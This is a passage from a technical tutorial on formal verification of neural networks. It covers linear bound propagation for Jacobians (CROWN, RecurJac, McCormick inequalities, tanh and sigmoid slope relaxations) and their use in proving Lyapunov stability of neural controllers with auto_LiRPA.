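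Only $d_1$ and $d_2$ need a relaxation, and their inputs, $x$ and $p$, come from the original half. Since $\bar s$ and $\bar t$ are constants, the products containing them are linear. The backward pass from $\bar x$ reaches $x$ through both slope nodes and adds the two coefficients, as in any other graph.

### Gradients, CROWN coefficients and gradient bounds

Like backpropagation, CROWN's backward pass goes through the graph from output to input and carries a coefficient for each node. However, the coefficients of a CROWN bound are not gradients or bounds on the gradient, as the earlier CROWN example, $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+3$ on the interval from 0 to 2, shows.

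Automatic differentiation returns the gradient at one point, such as 2 at $x=1$ or 0 at $x=0$. These values don't bound the gradient anywhere else, so testing a condition on $\dot V$ this way checks only the sampled points.

**CROWN on the original graph** returns two lines that enclose the values of $F$. With $\alpha = 0$ they are

$$3 \;\le\; F(x) \;\le\; 1.5x + 3.$$

The coefficients of $x$ in the two lines are 0 and 1.5. They don't bound the derivative of $F$, which reaches 2 and never equals 1.5. The lines bound only the function's values, and a function can oscillate steeply while staying between them.

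The rules of automatic differentiation supply the nodes added to the graph, and CROWN bounds them as it would any other function. This gives guaranteed bounds on the derivative throughout the interval, here 0 and 2. A Lyapunov condition requires bounds of this kind.

### ReLU networks and the Clarke Jacobian

A ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, but no derivative at zero. Shi and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary Jacobian with the Clarke Jacobian, which is a set of matrices. At a point $x$, this set contains every limit of Jacobians along a sequence of points that converges to $x$ and at which the network is differentiable, as well as all weighted averages of those limits. For a single ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval $[0,1]$. Wherever the network is smooth, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian.

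The recursion carries over if each slope at a kink may take any value in $[0,1]$. Shi and colleagues treat every matrix it produces as a Clarke Jacobian, but the chain rule can also produce matrices that aren't. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ and so has slope 1 everywhere, but the recursion allows any slope from 0 to 2 at $x=0$. The extra matrices can loosen a bound but can't make it invalid.

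If the bounds on a neuron's pre-activation $z$ over a box are both negative, its slope $d$ is 0; if both are positive, $d$ is 1. If the bounds have opposite signs, $d$ is uncertain, and the verifier has to relax the product $Jd$, where $J$ is the neuron's entry in $J_{i+1}$.

Since $d$ is between 0 and 1, the product lies between 0 and $J$:

$$\min(J, 0) \;\le\; Jd \;\le\; \max(J, 0).$$

The right-hand side is $\mathrm{ReLU}(J)$ and the left-hand side is $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-J)$, so the verifier can reuse its lines for ReLU. If the intermediate bounds on $J$ are $L < 0 < U$, the result is

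$$\frac{L\,(U - J)}{U - L} \;\le\; Jd \;\le\; \frac{U\,(J - L)}{U - L}.$$

If $J$ can't be negative, the lower and upper bounds are 0 and $J$, and if it can't be positive, they are $J$ and 0. For $J$ between $-1.5$ and $1.5$, the two lines are $0.5J - 0.75$ and $0.5J + 0.75$.

Shi and colleagues prove that any other pair of lines in $J$ that holds for every $d$ in $[0,1]$ is looser than these at every point strictly between $L$ and $U$. These lines have no free slope to tune, unlike the lower line of an ordinary ReLU.

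The relaxation treats $d$ as a free variable, although $z$, and hence $x$, determines it. The backward pass then goes from $J_1$ to $J_2$ and on to $J_n$, which is the constant $W_n$, so the final bound on the Jacobian is a number rather than a linear function of $x$. That is enough for a Lipschitz constant, which depends only on the largest value over the box. It is a disadvantage for $\dot V = \nabla V \cdot f$, because $f$ also depends on $x$, and a constant bound on $\nabla V$ can't capture cancellation between the two factors.

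The same paper extends the method to other activations by replacing $[0,1]$ with the range of $\sigma'(z)$ over the box, which again discards the dependence on $x$. For tanh and sigmoid, Li and colleagues' 2025 paper instead bounds $\sigma'(z)$ by linear functions of $z$, which preserves that dependence.

Kinks are a problem only for functions that the verifier has to differentiate. A ReLU controller's kinks need no special handling, because $\dot V$ contains the controller's output but not its derivative.

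### Why RecurJac is looser

An earlier algorithm, which Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *RecurJac*, also bounds the Jacobian layer by layer, starting from the last. They designed it specifically for Jacobians, without a computation graph. Shi and colleagues show that it is equivalent to their own method with a weaker relaxation. When $L < 0 < U$ and the slope is uncertain, RecurJac uses

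$$L \;\le\; Jd \;\le\; U,$$

which are two horizontal lines. The area between them is $(U-L)^2$, and the sloped lines cut this exactly in half. RecurJac also uses horizontal lines for most products in which the slope is known to be 0 or 1, although those products are already linear and need no relaxation. The exception is the second-to-last layer.

The greater cost is that a horizontal line has coefficient 0 on $J$. The backward pass stops there, and anything that the entries of $J_{i+1}$ have in common is lost. The following network, on the interval from $-1$ to 1, shows the effect:

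$$H(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2s-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2-s), \qquad s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+\tfrac12) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12).$$

Since $s$ stays between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-s)$ always has a positive input, so its slope is 1. The other three slopes are uncertain, and we write them as $d$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(2s-1)$ and $e_1$, $e_2$ for the two ReLUs inside $s$. The derivatives of $H$ with respect to the outputs of those two ReLUs are $q_1 = 2d-1$ and $q_2 = 1-2d$, both between $-1$ and 1, and the full derivative is $H' = e_1 q_1 + e_2 q_2$.

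RecurJac bounds each product by $-1$ and 1 and gets $[-2, 2]$ for the sum. Shi and colleagues bound the products from above by the lines $\tfrac12(q_1+1)$ and $\tfrac12(q_2+1)$, which add up to $1 + \tfrac12(q_1+q_2)$. When the backward pass continues to the previous operation, $q_1$ and $q_2$ cancel, leaving an upper bound of 1. By the same argument, the lower bound is $-1$. Both bounds are exact because $H$ has slope $-1$ just to the left of zero and slope 1 just to the right.

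A general product relaxation isn't necessarily tighter than RecurJac's. Shi and colleagues report that the one they used in earlier work on Transformers would be about as loose here.

### How tight the bounds are in practice

Shi and colleagues tested their method on local Lipschitz constants. A local Lipschitz constant bounds how much the output can change relative to the input within a small box around a given point. If the size of a change is the largest absolute value among its coordinates, the constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the Jacobian, anywhere in the box. The graph therefore also needs an absolute value operation, which a chord bounds from above.

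Shi and colleagues compared their bounds with those of four methods besides RecurJac. The simplest multiplies the norms of all the weight matrices. LipMIP computes the exact Lipschitz constant by mixed-integer programming, and LipBaB combines interval arithmetic with branch and bound. LipSDP uses semidefinite programming and measures changes by Euclidean distance, so they had to convert its results and gave them for reference only.

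Their own branch and bound splits on the signs of neurons in the original half, as beta-CROWN does. Each split fixes the neuron's slope at 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. The method chooses each neuron based on the gap that splitting it closes in the added half, estimated as $\tfrac12(U-L)^2$ times the neuron's coefficient in the bound.

The table gives the upper bounds, with run times in seconds in brackets. Smaller bounds are tighter. The first two networks have three fully connected layers and a 16-dimensional synthetic input. The other two classify MNIST images of handwritten digits, and their results are averages over 100 images.

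| Method | Width 64 | Width 128 | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 33.02 (0.01) | 49.39 (0.00) | 3,257 (0.00) | 80,240 (0.00) |
| LipMIP, at time limit | 102.64 (1,000) | 456.89 (1,000) | 14,219 (121) | no bound |
| LipBaB | 30.59 (63) | 73.71 (61) | 948 (63) | no bound |
| RecurJac | 20.25 (17) | 47.23 (17) | 1,091 (0.2) | 12,515 (115) |
| Shi and colleagues, no branching | 17.45 (6) | 35.66 (7) | 688 (5) | 5,473 (8) |
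| Shi and colleagues, branching | 16.30 (14) | 28.69 (60) | 397 (52) | 5,459 (60) |

LipMIP finished on a smaller network with 32 neurons per layer, giving the exact value of 12.13 in 16 seconds. Without branching, the new method gave an upper bound of 12.28 in 7 seconds, about 1 percent higher. This comparison is a useful check because a valid upper bound can't be below the exact value.

The original RecurJac code couldn't handle larger convolutional networks, so Shi and colleagues put its relaxation into their own implementation. Everything else is the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the sloped lines. These lines made the bounds about 4 times smaller on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network and 12 times smaller on a six-layer one. On TinyImageNet, the factors were 5 and 28. A run took between 11 and 137 seconds on one GPU. The bound for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network was still over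 a million, which is hardly useful in itself.

Two further experiments are more relevant to control. In the first, depth increased while the width stayed at 32. With eight layers, RecurJac's bound was 195, worse than the 181 from multiplying norms. The new method reached 36 without branching and 30 with it. But with two layers, RecurJac was slightly tighter than the new method without branching (15.45 against 16.00). This may be because the two methods started from different pre-activation bounds; the proof that relates them assumes equal bounds on the slopes.

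The second experiment enlarged the box around the input. At a radius of 0.01, the new method matched the exact value, 15.49. At 0.2, its bound was 40.34 without branching and 32.70 with it. The product of norms, which holds for every input, stayed at 33.02, and LipSDP stayed at 27.27. Over the larger box, the new method therefore gave a tighter bound than the product of norms only with branching. Shi and colleagues intended their method for small neighbourhoods, but stability proofs have to cover much larger boxes, so they depend heavily on branching.

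Verifying a Lyapunov condition requires proving the sign of an expression that contains a derivative. Shi and colleagues tested how often they could prove the sign of a derivative in a four-layer network with 512 neurons per hidden layer, trained to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied only one feature, over its whole range, and tried to prove that the derivative of the high-income score with respect to that feature was positive throughout. They succeeded for 40 people when the feature was age and 98 when it was hours worked per week, compared with 32 and 95 using RecurJac.

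### Building V-dot with JacobianOP

auto_LiRPA builds the extended graph automatically. The user marks where a derivative belongs with the `JacobianOP` operator, and the library adds the gradient nodes when it prepares to compute bounds. The following lines, slightly shortened from the tutorial by Li and colleagues, define a graph that outputs $V$ and $\dot V$. They belong to a PyTorch module that already contains the Lyapunov function, the controller and the dynamics.

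```python
from auto_LiRPA.jacobian import JacobianOP

def forward(self, x):
    x = x.clone().requires_grad_(True)
    V = self.lyapunov(x)
    x_dot = self.dynamics(x, self.controller(x))
    dVdx = JacobianOP.apply(V, x).squeeze(1)
    V_dot = torch.sum(dVdx * x_dot, dim=1, keepdim=True)
    return torch.cat((V, V_dot), dim=1)
```

`JacobianOP.apply(V, x)` represents the gradient of $V$ with respect to the state. `squeeze(1)` removes the dimension of length one that results from $V$ having a single output. The next line computes $\dot V = \nabla V \cdot f$, which adds another product of two varying quantities for each state variable.

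The stability condition contains both $V$ and $\dot V$, so the module returns both, joined because the solver accepts only one output tensor. The state $x$ enters this graph through $V$, the controller, the dynamics and the slopes of the added half, which depend on the pre-activations of $V$. The backward pass again sums the coefficients from all of these places.

The user can also compute bounds without the full verifier by wrapping the module in `BoundedModule`, describing the box and calling `compute_bounds`, as the auto_LiRPA quick-start guide explains. This gives bounds over one box but doesn't include the branch and bound that stability proofs usually need.

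### Who introduced what

Published accounts differ on when verifiers gained support for Jacobians. Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that bound propagation for the Jacobians of common operators was "previously not supported in any NN verifiers". But the auto_LiRPA change log lists bounds on Jacobians, Jacobian-vector products and local Lipschitz constants under November 2022. The library's developers credit this feature in their documentation to a paper by Shi and colleagues. Huan Zhang is an author of both papers, so Li and colleagues almost certainly knew about the earlier work.

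The claim in the 2025 paper is wrong if taken literally. A narrower version is defensible because the 2022 experiments concerned ReLU networks and Lipschitz constants, while Lyapunov functions usually need smooth activations. A later entry in the auto_LiRPA change log supports this reading. It describes extending the existing Jacobian support to "more nonlinear operators", such as tanh and sigmoid, and links this to continuous-time Lyapunov stability.

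For tanh and sigmoid, the new work mainly tightened the bounds. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that auto_LiRPA could already relax every component of the two derivatives. For example, $\tanh'(x) = 1 - \tanh^2(x)$ needs only tanh and a square. Chaining those relaxations gave bounds that were too loose, so they derived linear bounds for each derivative as a single operation.

Bounding a Jacobian over a region predates this work. RecurJac did so in 2019. *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) propagated intervals for values and derivatives forward through a program together. Shi and colleagues introduced the extended graph for linear bound propagation and the optimal lines for ReLU slopes. The 2025 paper added the tighter relaxations for smooth activations and used them in alpha-beta-CROWN to prove Lyapunov conditions.

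## Bounding activation slopes and products

Two kinds of operation in the extended graph still need linear bounds: activation slopes and products of two varying quantities. If these bounds are loose, the final bound on $\dot V$ can be useless.

### The shape of tanh' and sigmoid'

The slopes of the two activations that Li and colleagues treat in their 2025 paper are

$$\tanh'(x) = 1 - \tanh^2(x), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}'(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\bigr).$$

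The derivatives of tanh and sigmoid are bell-shaped. They peak at $x=0$, with heights 1 and $\tfrac14$ respectively, and fall towards zero on either side. They are the same curve at different scales, since $\mathrm{sigmoid}'(x) = \tfrac14\tanh'(x/2)$.

A bell is concave near its peak and convex in its tails. It changes from one to the other at its inflection points, where the second derivative is zero. With $t = \tanh(x)$, whose derivative is $1-t^2$,

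$$\frac{d}{dx}(1-t^2) = -2t(1-t^2), \qquad \frac{d^2}{dx^2}(1-t^2) = -2(1-t^2)(1-3t^2).$$

The second expression is zero when $t^2 = \tfrac13$, which gives

$$x = \pm\tfrac12\ln(2+\sqrt3) \approx \pm 0.658.$$

The curve of sigmoid' is twice as wide, so its inflection points are at about $\pm 1.317$. Each curve is at two thirds of its peak height at its own inflection points.

### Chords and tangents

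Suppose the input $z$ of the slope lies between $\ell$ and $u$, and call the inflection points $\pm r$. Li and colleagues assume $\ell + u \ge 0$, which loses nothing because the verifier can mirror any other interval. That leaves three cases:

| Interval | Curve | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-r \le \ell$ and $u \le r$ | concave | chord | tangent at any point of the interval |
| $\ell \ge r$ | convex | tangent at any point of the interval | chord |
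| $\ell < r < u$ | mixed | tangent in the tail, or chord | tangent near the peak, or chord |

The first two cases use the standard rule for curves that bend only one way. For example, *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) places the chord of the sigmoid itself below the curve to the right of zero, where the sigmoid is concave, and above the curve to the left.

In the mixed case, a tangent in the right-hand tail lies below the tail but may cut through the curve further left. Let $d_\ell$ be the point whose tangent passes through the curve's left end, at $z = \ell$. Tangents at points further right pass below that end, so the lower line can be the tangent at any point from $d_\ell$ to $u$. If $u \le d_\ell$, the lower line is the chord.

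For the upper line, a tangent near the peak lies above the peak but may fall below the curve before it reaches $u$. Let $d_u$ be the point whose tangent passes through the curve's endpoint at $u$. Tangents at points between 0 and $d_u$ are flatter and pass above that endpoint, so any of them can serve as the upper line. If $\ell \ge d_u$, the upper line is the chord.

For tanh' on $[0, 2]$, the condition for $d_\ell$ simplifies to $\sinh(2d_\ell) = 4d_\ell$, so $d_\ell \approx 1.089$. Since $u = 2$ is larger, the lower line is a tangent, and its midpoint choice touches the curve at 1.544. Solving numerically for the other point gives $d_u \approx 0.274$. Li and colleagues suggest moving the upper tangent point from 0 to $d_u$ in proportion as $\ell$ moves from $-u$ to $d_u$, which puts it at 0.241 here. The result is

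$$0.637 - 0.304z \;\le\; \tanh'(z) \;\le\; 1.052 - 0.446z.$$

The average gap between these lines is 0.27, compared with 0.93 for horizontal lines at the smallest and largest values of tanh' on this interval.

### Direct relaxation against composition

Li and colleagues rejected the alternative of relaxing $y = \tanh(x)$ and $1-y^2$ separately because it was too loose. An example on the interval $[0, 0.6]$, with every tangent taken at a midpoint, shows where the looseness comes from.

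The whole interval lies inside the concave part of tanh', so the direct relaxation uses the chord below and the tangent at 0.3 above:

$$1 - 0.481x \;\le\; \tanh'(x) \;\le\; 1.075 - 0.533x.$$

The average gap between two lines over an interval equals their gap at the midpoint. At the midpoint $x = 0.3$, the lines are at 0.856 and 0.915, so the average gap is 0.059.

Composition starts with tanh, which is also concave on this interval:

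$$0.895x \;\le\; y \;\le\; 0.915x + 0.017.$$

Since $y$ runs from 0 to 0.537, the square lies between its midpoint tangent and its chord:

$$0.537y - 0.072 \;\le\; y^2 \;\le\; 0.537y.$$

Subtracting the square from 1 turns its inequalities round. The lower bound on $1-y^2$ therefore needs the upper line for $y$, and the upper bound needs the lower line:

$$0.991 - 0.491x \;\le\; \tanh'(x) \;\le\; 1.072 - 0.481x.$$

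At the midpoint, these lines are at 0.844 and 0.928, a gap of 0.084, about 40 percent more than with the direct relaxation. The square accounts for 0.072 of the gap. The remaining 0.012 is the tanh's own gap of 0.023 multiplied by the slope 0.537.

The advantage of the direct relaxation depends on the interval. On $[0, 2]$, the average gap is 0.27 for the direct lines and 0.50 for composition. On $[-0.6, 0.6]$, both methods give the same two horizontal lines.

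### Bounding a difference of two slopes

The extended graph of $g(x) = \tanh(x) - 0.5\tanh(2x)$ ended in the node

$$g'(x) = \tanh'(x) - \tanh'(2x).$$

On $0 \le x \le 0.3$, this derivative rises from 0 to 0.204. Interval arithmetic bounds its two terms separately. The first lies in $[0.915, 1]$ and the second in $[0.712, 1]$, so their difference lies in $[-0.085, 0.288]$. Shi and colleagues' method for smooth activations would return the same interval here, because it keeps only the range of each slope.

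The linear method keeps the dependence on $x$. The inputs $x$ and $2x$ stay inside the concave part of tanh', so each slope gets a chord below and a midpoint tangent above:

$$1 - 0.283x \;\le\; \tanh'(x) \;\le\; 1.022 - 0.291x,$$

$$1 - 0.961x \;\le\; \tanh'(2x) \;\le\; 1.075 - 1.066x.$$

The lower bound on $g'$ is the lower line of the first slope minus the upper line of the second:

$$g'(x) \;\ge\; (1 - 0.283x) - (1.075 - 1.066x) = -0.075 + 0.783x.$$

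This is smallest at $x=0$, where it equals $-0.075$. In the same way,

$$g'(x) \;\le\; (1.022 - 0.291x) - (1 - 0.961x) = 0.022 + 0.670x,$$

which is largest at $x = 0.3$, where it equals 0.223 before rounding of the coefficients.

The lower bound barely improves on the interval result, mainly because the midpoint is a poor tangent point. Any tangent point in the interval is valid. Moving the one for $\tanh'(2x)$ to $2x = 0.071$ changes the upper line to $1.005 - 0.283x$. Its coefficient of $x$ then cancels that of the first slope, leaving a lower bound of $-0.005$. Moving the tangent point for $\tanh'(x)$ to $x = 0.3$ lowers the upper bound to 0.204.

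| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | $-0.085$ | 0.288 |
| Linear bounds, midpoint tangents | $-0.075$ | 0.223 |
| Linear bounds, best tangents | $-0.005$ | 0.204 |
| True range | 0 | 0.204 |

The best tangent point therefore depends on the rest of the expression, as does the best slope $\alpha$ in the relaxation of a ReLU, so the tangent point is a suitable parameter for alpha-CROWN to tune.

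Splitting the interval also tightens the lower bound, even with midpoint tangents. On $[0.15, 0.3]$ the bound is 0.052, which proves that $g$ increases there. On $[0, 0.15]$ it is $-0.022$, still negative but less than a third of its earlier magnitude. Further splitting cannot make the bound positive on a piece that contains $x=0$, because $g'(0) = 0$.

### The McCormick inequalities

A product $xy$ is harder to enclose because its graph is a saddle, which bends up in one direction and down in another. Suppose that $x$ lies in $[\ell_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[\ell_y, u_y]$. Then $x - \ell_x$ and $y - \ell_y$ are both non-negative, and so is their product:

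$$(x-\ell_x)(y-\ell_y) \ge 0.$$

Multiplying this out and moving everything except $xy$ to the right gives a linear lower bound on $xy$. The other three pairings of ends work in the same way, and together they give the McCormick inequalities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
xy &\ge \ell_x y + \ell_y(x - \ell_x), \\
xy &\ge u_x y + u_y(x - u_x), \\
xy &\le u_x y + \ell_y(x - u_x), \\
xy &\le \ell_x y + u_y(x - \ell_x).
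\end{aligned}
$$

Each right-hand side is a plane over the rectangle of possible $(x, y)$. The derivation also gives the error of each plane. For the first one it is exactly $(x-\ell_x)(y-\ell_y)$. This is zero along two sides of the rectangle and largest at the opposite corner, where it equals

$$(u_x-\ell_x)(u_y-\ell_y),$$

the product of the two interval widths. The other three planes have the same largest error, each at a different corner.

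The backward pass can carry only one lower plane and one upper plane per product, but Li and colleagues note in the tutorial that any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower bound, and likewise for the upper ones. To find the error of an equal mixture, let $p$ and $q$ be the positions of $x$ and $y$ within their intervals, from 0 at the lower end to 1 at the upper end. The equal mixture of the lower planes has the error

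$$\tfrac12\bigl(pq + (1-p)(1-q)\bigr)(u_x-\ell_x)(u_y-\ell_y).$$

The expression in large brackets is at most 1, which it reaches at two opposite corners. The largest error is therefore half the product of the widths, and no other mixture makes it smaller. The average error over the rectangle is a quarter of the product of the widths for a single plane and for any mixture, so mixing spreads the error more evenly without reducing the average.

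### Products in V-dot

The earlier double integrator example, with $u = -x_1 - x_2$ and $V = \tfrac32x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2$, is simple enough to follow through by hand. Written as a sum of products,

$$\dot V = (3x_1+x_2)\,x_2 + (x_1+2x_2)(-x_1-x_2),$$

which simplifies to $-x_1^2 - x_2^2$. The verifier doesn't simplify the formula, so it has to relax both products. On the box where $x_1$ and $x_2$ each run from 0.4 to 0.6, the true maximum of $\dot V$ is $-0.32$.

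Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.44 for the first product and $-0.96$ for the second. These bounds add up to 0.48, which is positive, so they can't prove that $V$ decreases.

For the linear bounds, take the gradient component as the first factor of each product and the component of $f$ as the second. The third McCormick inequality then gives

$$(3x_1+x_2)\,x_2 \;\le\; 1.2x_1 + 2.8x_2 - 0.96,$$

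$$(x_1+2x_2)(-x_1-x_2) \;\le\; -3x_1 - 4.2x_2 + 2.16.$$

Adding them gives $\dot V \le -1.8x_1 - 1.4x_2 + 1.2$, which is at most $-0.08$ on the box, so $V$ decreases there. Using the fourth inequality for both products instead gives $\dot V \le -0.2x_1 - 0.6x_2$, which is at most $-0.32$, the exact maximum of $\dot V$. The equal mixture gives an upper bound of $-0.20$.

The differences match the error formula. The true maximum is at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.4$, the corner where the third inequality has its largest error for the second product. The factors of that product have intervals of width 0.6 and 0.4, so the plane is too high there by $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, and the mixture is too high by 0.12.

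On the mirrored box, from $-0.6$ to $-0.4$ in both variables, the third inequality gives the exact bound and the fourth gives $-0.08$. A fixed choice of plane therefore gives a poor bound on some boxes. The weight of the mixture is a free parameter, like the tangent point of a slope, so the verifier can optimise it for each box.

### Jacobian entries multiplied by slopes

In a network's Jacobian, the two factors are an entry $J$ and an activation slope $d$. The lines that Shi and colleagues derived for uncertain ReLU slopes turn out to be a particular McCormick mixture. Let $J$ lie in $[L, U]$ with $L < 0 < U$, and let $d$ lie in $[0, 1]$. The two upper planes are

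$$Jd \le Ud \qquad\text{and}\qquad Jd \le J + Ld - L.$$

Giving them the weights $-L/(U-L)$ and $U/(U-L)$ makes the terms in $d$ cancel, which leaves

$$Jd \;\le\; \frac{U(J-L)}{U-L}.$$

This is their upper line. For a ReLU, dropping $d$ makes sense because an uncertain slope jumps between 0 and 1, and a line in the pre-activation gives little information about it. The slope of tanh changes smoothly, so a mixture that keeps $d$ can pass useful information back to the state $x$ through the lines for tanh'.

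Relaxing sigmoid' directly is tighter partly because it avoids a product. The composed relaxation multiplies $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ by $1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, and the McCormick inequalities bound this product as if the two factors could vary independently. On $[0, 1.2]$, with midpoint tangents for the sigmoid, the composed relaxation has an average gap of 0.039 whichever upper plane the verifier uses, compared with 0.015 for the direct relaxation. The composed gap is therefore 2.6 times the direct one. For tanh' on the corresponding interval, the ratio is 1.4, because composition uses a square instead of a general product.

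The general approach is older than Li and colleagues' relaxations of the two slopes, which they call novel. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) bounds the derivatives of networks trained to satisfy differential equations. It encloses activation slopes between lines and applies the McCormick inequalities to the products in the chain rule. To save time, it substitutes linear bounds already computed for the pre-activations instead of continuing the backward pass from the slopes through the original network. Those bounds don't depend on the expression in which the slope appears, so they can be looser than those from a full backward pass.

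### Counting the products

For a system with $n$ state variables,

$$\dot V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\,f_i(x)$$

contains $n$ products, one per state variable. Computing the gradient of $V$ may add many more. The chain rule works back from the output and multiplies one Jacobian entry by one slope at every hidden neuron. The product needs a McCormick relaxation only if both factors vary.

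If the output layer is linear, the last hidden layer adds no such products, because the Jacobian entries that reach it are fixed weights. In deeper networks, each neuron in the earlier layers adds one such product.

A sigmoid on the output increases the number of products. Li and colleagues' 2025 paper uses $V(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(N(x))$, where $N$ is a network with a linear output. The chain rule then starts with $\mathrm{sigmoid}'(N(x))$, which varies with the state. Every entry that reaches the last hidden layer contains this factor, so every hidden neuron adds a product.

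The table gives the total for tanh or sigmoid activations, with $m_1$ and $m_2$ neurons in the first and second hidden layers. The example has six state variables and 32 neurons per layer.

| Network for $V$ | Products in $\dot V$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, linear output | $n$ | 6 |
| One hidden layer, sigmoid output | $n + m_1$ | 38 |
| Two hidden layers, linear output | $n + m_1$ | 38 |
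| Two hidden layers, sigmoid output | $n + m_1 + m_2$ | 70 |

For ReLU networks the count can be lower, because a neuron whose input keeps the same sign over the box has a constant slope. A tanh neuron's slope varies unless its pre-activation is constant.

The dynamics may also contain products. The double integrator has none, but in the planar quadrotor, the total thrust multiplies both the sine and the cosine of the tilt angle. The equations for a cart balancing a pole contain a squared angular velocity multiplied by a sine and a cosine, and a division by an expression that depends on the angle. These operations would be in the graph in discrete time as well. The products with the gradient appear only in continuous time, and Li and colleagues name them as a main obstacle to verifying systems with more state variables.

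It is possible to avoid the products that come from the sigmoid output by rewriting the condition. Since $\nabla V = V(1-V)\nabla N$ and the factor $V(1-V)$ is always positive, dividing $\dot V \le -\kappa V$ by it gives

$$\nabla N(x)\cdot f(x) \;\le\; -\frac{\kappa}{1-V(x)} = -\kappa\bigl(1+e^{N(x)}\bigr).$$

The two conditions are equivalent, but the second differentiates only $N$. It replaces the sigmoid's slope with an exponential of a single quantity, an operation alpha-beta-CROWN already supports. For a network with one hidden layer, this reduces the count from $n + m_1$ back to $n$. The levels also carry over, because $V(x) \le c$ is equivalent to $N(x) \le \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$.

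## Running the verification and reading its result

The verifier checks only the inequality it is given, which may not imply stability. To prove stability, the user must also choose the box, confirm that the target is an equilibrium and encode the condition correctly.

### The procedure in order

1. Fix the box $B$. It must contain the equilibrium and the states of interest. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues settle the box during training. They simulate trajectories from the current estimate of the region of attraction, stretch the box to include every state that the converging ones visit, and then enlarge it a little further. For the double integrator, the half-widths grew from 1 and 1 to 27.6 and 9.6.
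2. Check the equilibrium input by evaluating $u(x^*)$ and $f(x^*)$ once. The second must be zero up to rounding. The main run can miss an error here.
3. Build a graph that returns $V$ and $\dot V$, using `JacobianOP` for the gradient. The first dimension of the input, which numbers the states in a batch, must stay unchanged. The solver accepts only strict inequalities on the outputs. If the condition contains $\kappa$, the graph can return $\dot V + \kappa V$ as a further output.
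4. Search for counterexamples with PGD. During training, Li and colleagues maximise $\min(\dot V,\; V - c_1,\; c_2 - V)$, which is positive only at states inside the band $c_1 < V < c_2$ where $V$ rises.
5. If the search finds nothing, run one bound pass over the whole box.
6. If that is inconclusive, split the box and continue with branch and bound. The intermediate bounds from step 5 serve as a starting point.
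7. Check the faces of the box in separate runs.

Li and colleagues run two tests that take less compute before they call the verifier for a formal proof. They first simulate trajectories from random starting states, then run PGD.

Verified-Intelligence's *Two Stage Neural Controller Training*, the code repository for the 2025 paper, labels the results "verified", "falsified" and "unknown" as "safe/unsat", "unsafe/sat" and "timeout", respectively. "Sat" and "unsat" refer to whether a violating state exists, so "unsat" means that none does. A successful run also prints "Final verified acc: 100.0%". This is the percentage of verification problems verified, of which there is only one, not the share of the region that the proof covers.

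### A proof in one variable

The system $\dot x = -x + x^3$ with

$$V(x) = \tfrac12\tanh^2(x), \qquad \nabla V(x) = \tanh(x)\,\bigl(1-\tanh^2(x)\bigr)$$

is small enough to verify by hand. The aim is to show that $V$ decreases on the box $[0.5, 0.9]$. There is no separate controller to check, and $f(0) = 0$. PGD would find no counterexample, since the largest value of $\dot V$ on the box is $-0.060$, at $x = 0.9$.

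Interval arithmetic bounds $-x$ by $-0.5$ and $x^3$ by $0.729$, so its upper bound on $f$ is $0.229$. Since the bound is positive, the verifier would have to split:

| Box | Upper bound on $f$ | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| $[0.5, 0.9]$ | $0.229$ | split |
| $[0.5, 0.7]$ | $-0.157$ | proved |
| $[0.7, 0.9]$ | $0.029$ | split |
| $[0.7, 0.8]$ | $-0.188$ | proved |
| $[0.8, 0.9]$ | $-0.071$ | proved |

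The proof needs three boxes and five bound computations. A linear bound needs only one box. For positive $x$ the curve $x^3$ is convex, so it lies below its chord:

$$x^3 \le 1.51x - 0.63, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad f(x) \le 0.51x - 0.63 \le -0.171.$$

This is the exact maximum of $f$ on the box, because the two terms in $x$ partly cancel before the maximisation.

For the gradient, a crude bound is enough. On the box, $\tanh(x)$ is at least 0.462 and its slope at least 0.487, so $\nabla V \ge 0.225$. With one factor at least 0.225 and the other at most $-0.171$, the product satisfies

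$$\dot V \le -0.225 \times 0.171 \approx -0.038.$$

The bound retains about two thirds of the true margin.

This result implies that every trajectory starting with $|x| \le 0.9$ reaches $|x| \le 0.5$ within 4 units of time. $V$ and $\dot V$ take the same values at $x$ and $-x$, so $V$ decreases on the whole band between $V(0.5) = 0.107$ and $V(0.9) = 0.257$. It has to fall by at most 0.150, and it falls at a rate of at least 0.038. Solving the equation of motion gives a time of 1.27 for the slowest trajectory. The calculation doesn't show what happens after a trajectory reaches $|x| \le 0.5$, and a real certificate would need a much smaller centre.

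### Which side to split

With several variables, the verifier must choose which side of a box to halve. Li and colleagues often prefer the side with the largest $|a_i|(u_i - \ell_i)$ to the longest side. Here $a$ holds the coefficients of the latest linear lower bound.

Which side is longest depends on the units. In the 2025 paper, the final box for the planar quadrotor has half-widths of about 12 to 20 for position, tilt and velocity, but 88.8 for angular velocity. The longest-side rule would therefore put the first three cuts along angular velocity, whether or not that variable matters most for $\dot V$. Measuring angles in degrees would change the order. Changing units does not affect the product of coefficient and width.

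It also predicts part of the benefit. The linear bound is lowest at one corner of the box. Cutting side $i$ in half raises the minimum of that linear function by $\tfrac12|a_i|(u_i-\ell_i)$ on the half without that corner. On the half with the corner, the bound improves only if the smaller box gives tighter relaxations.

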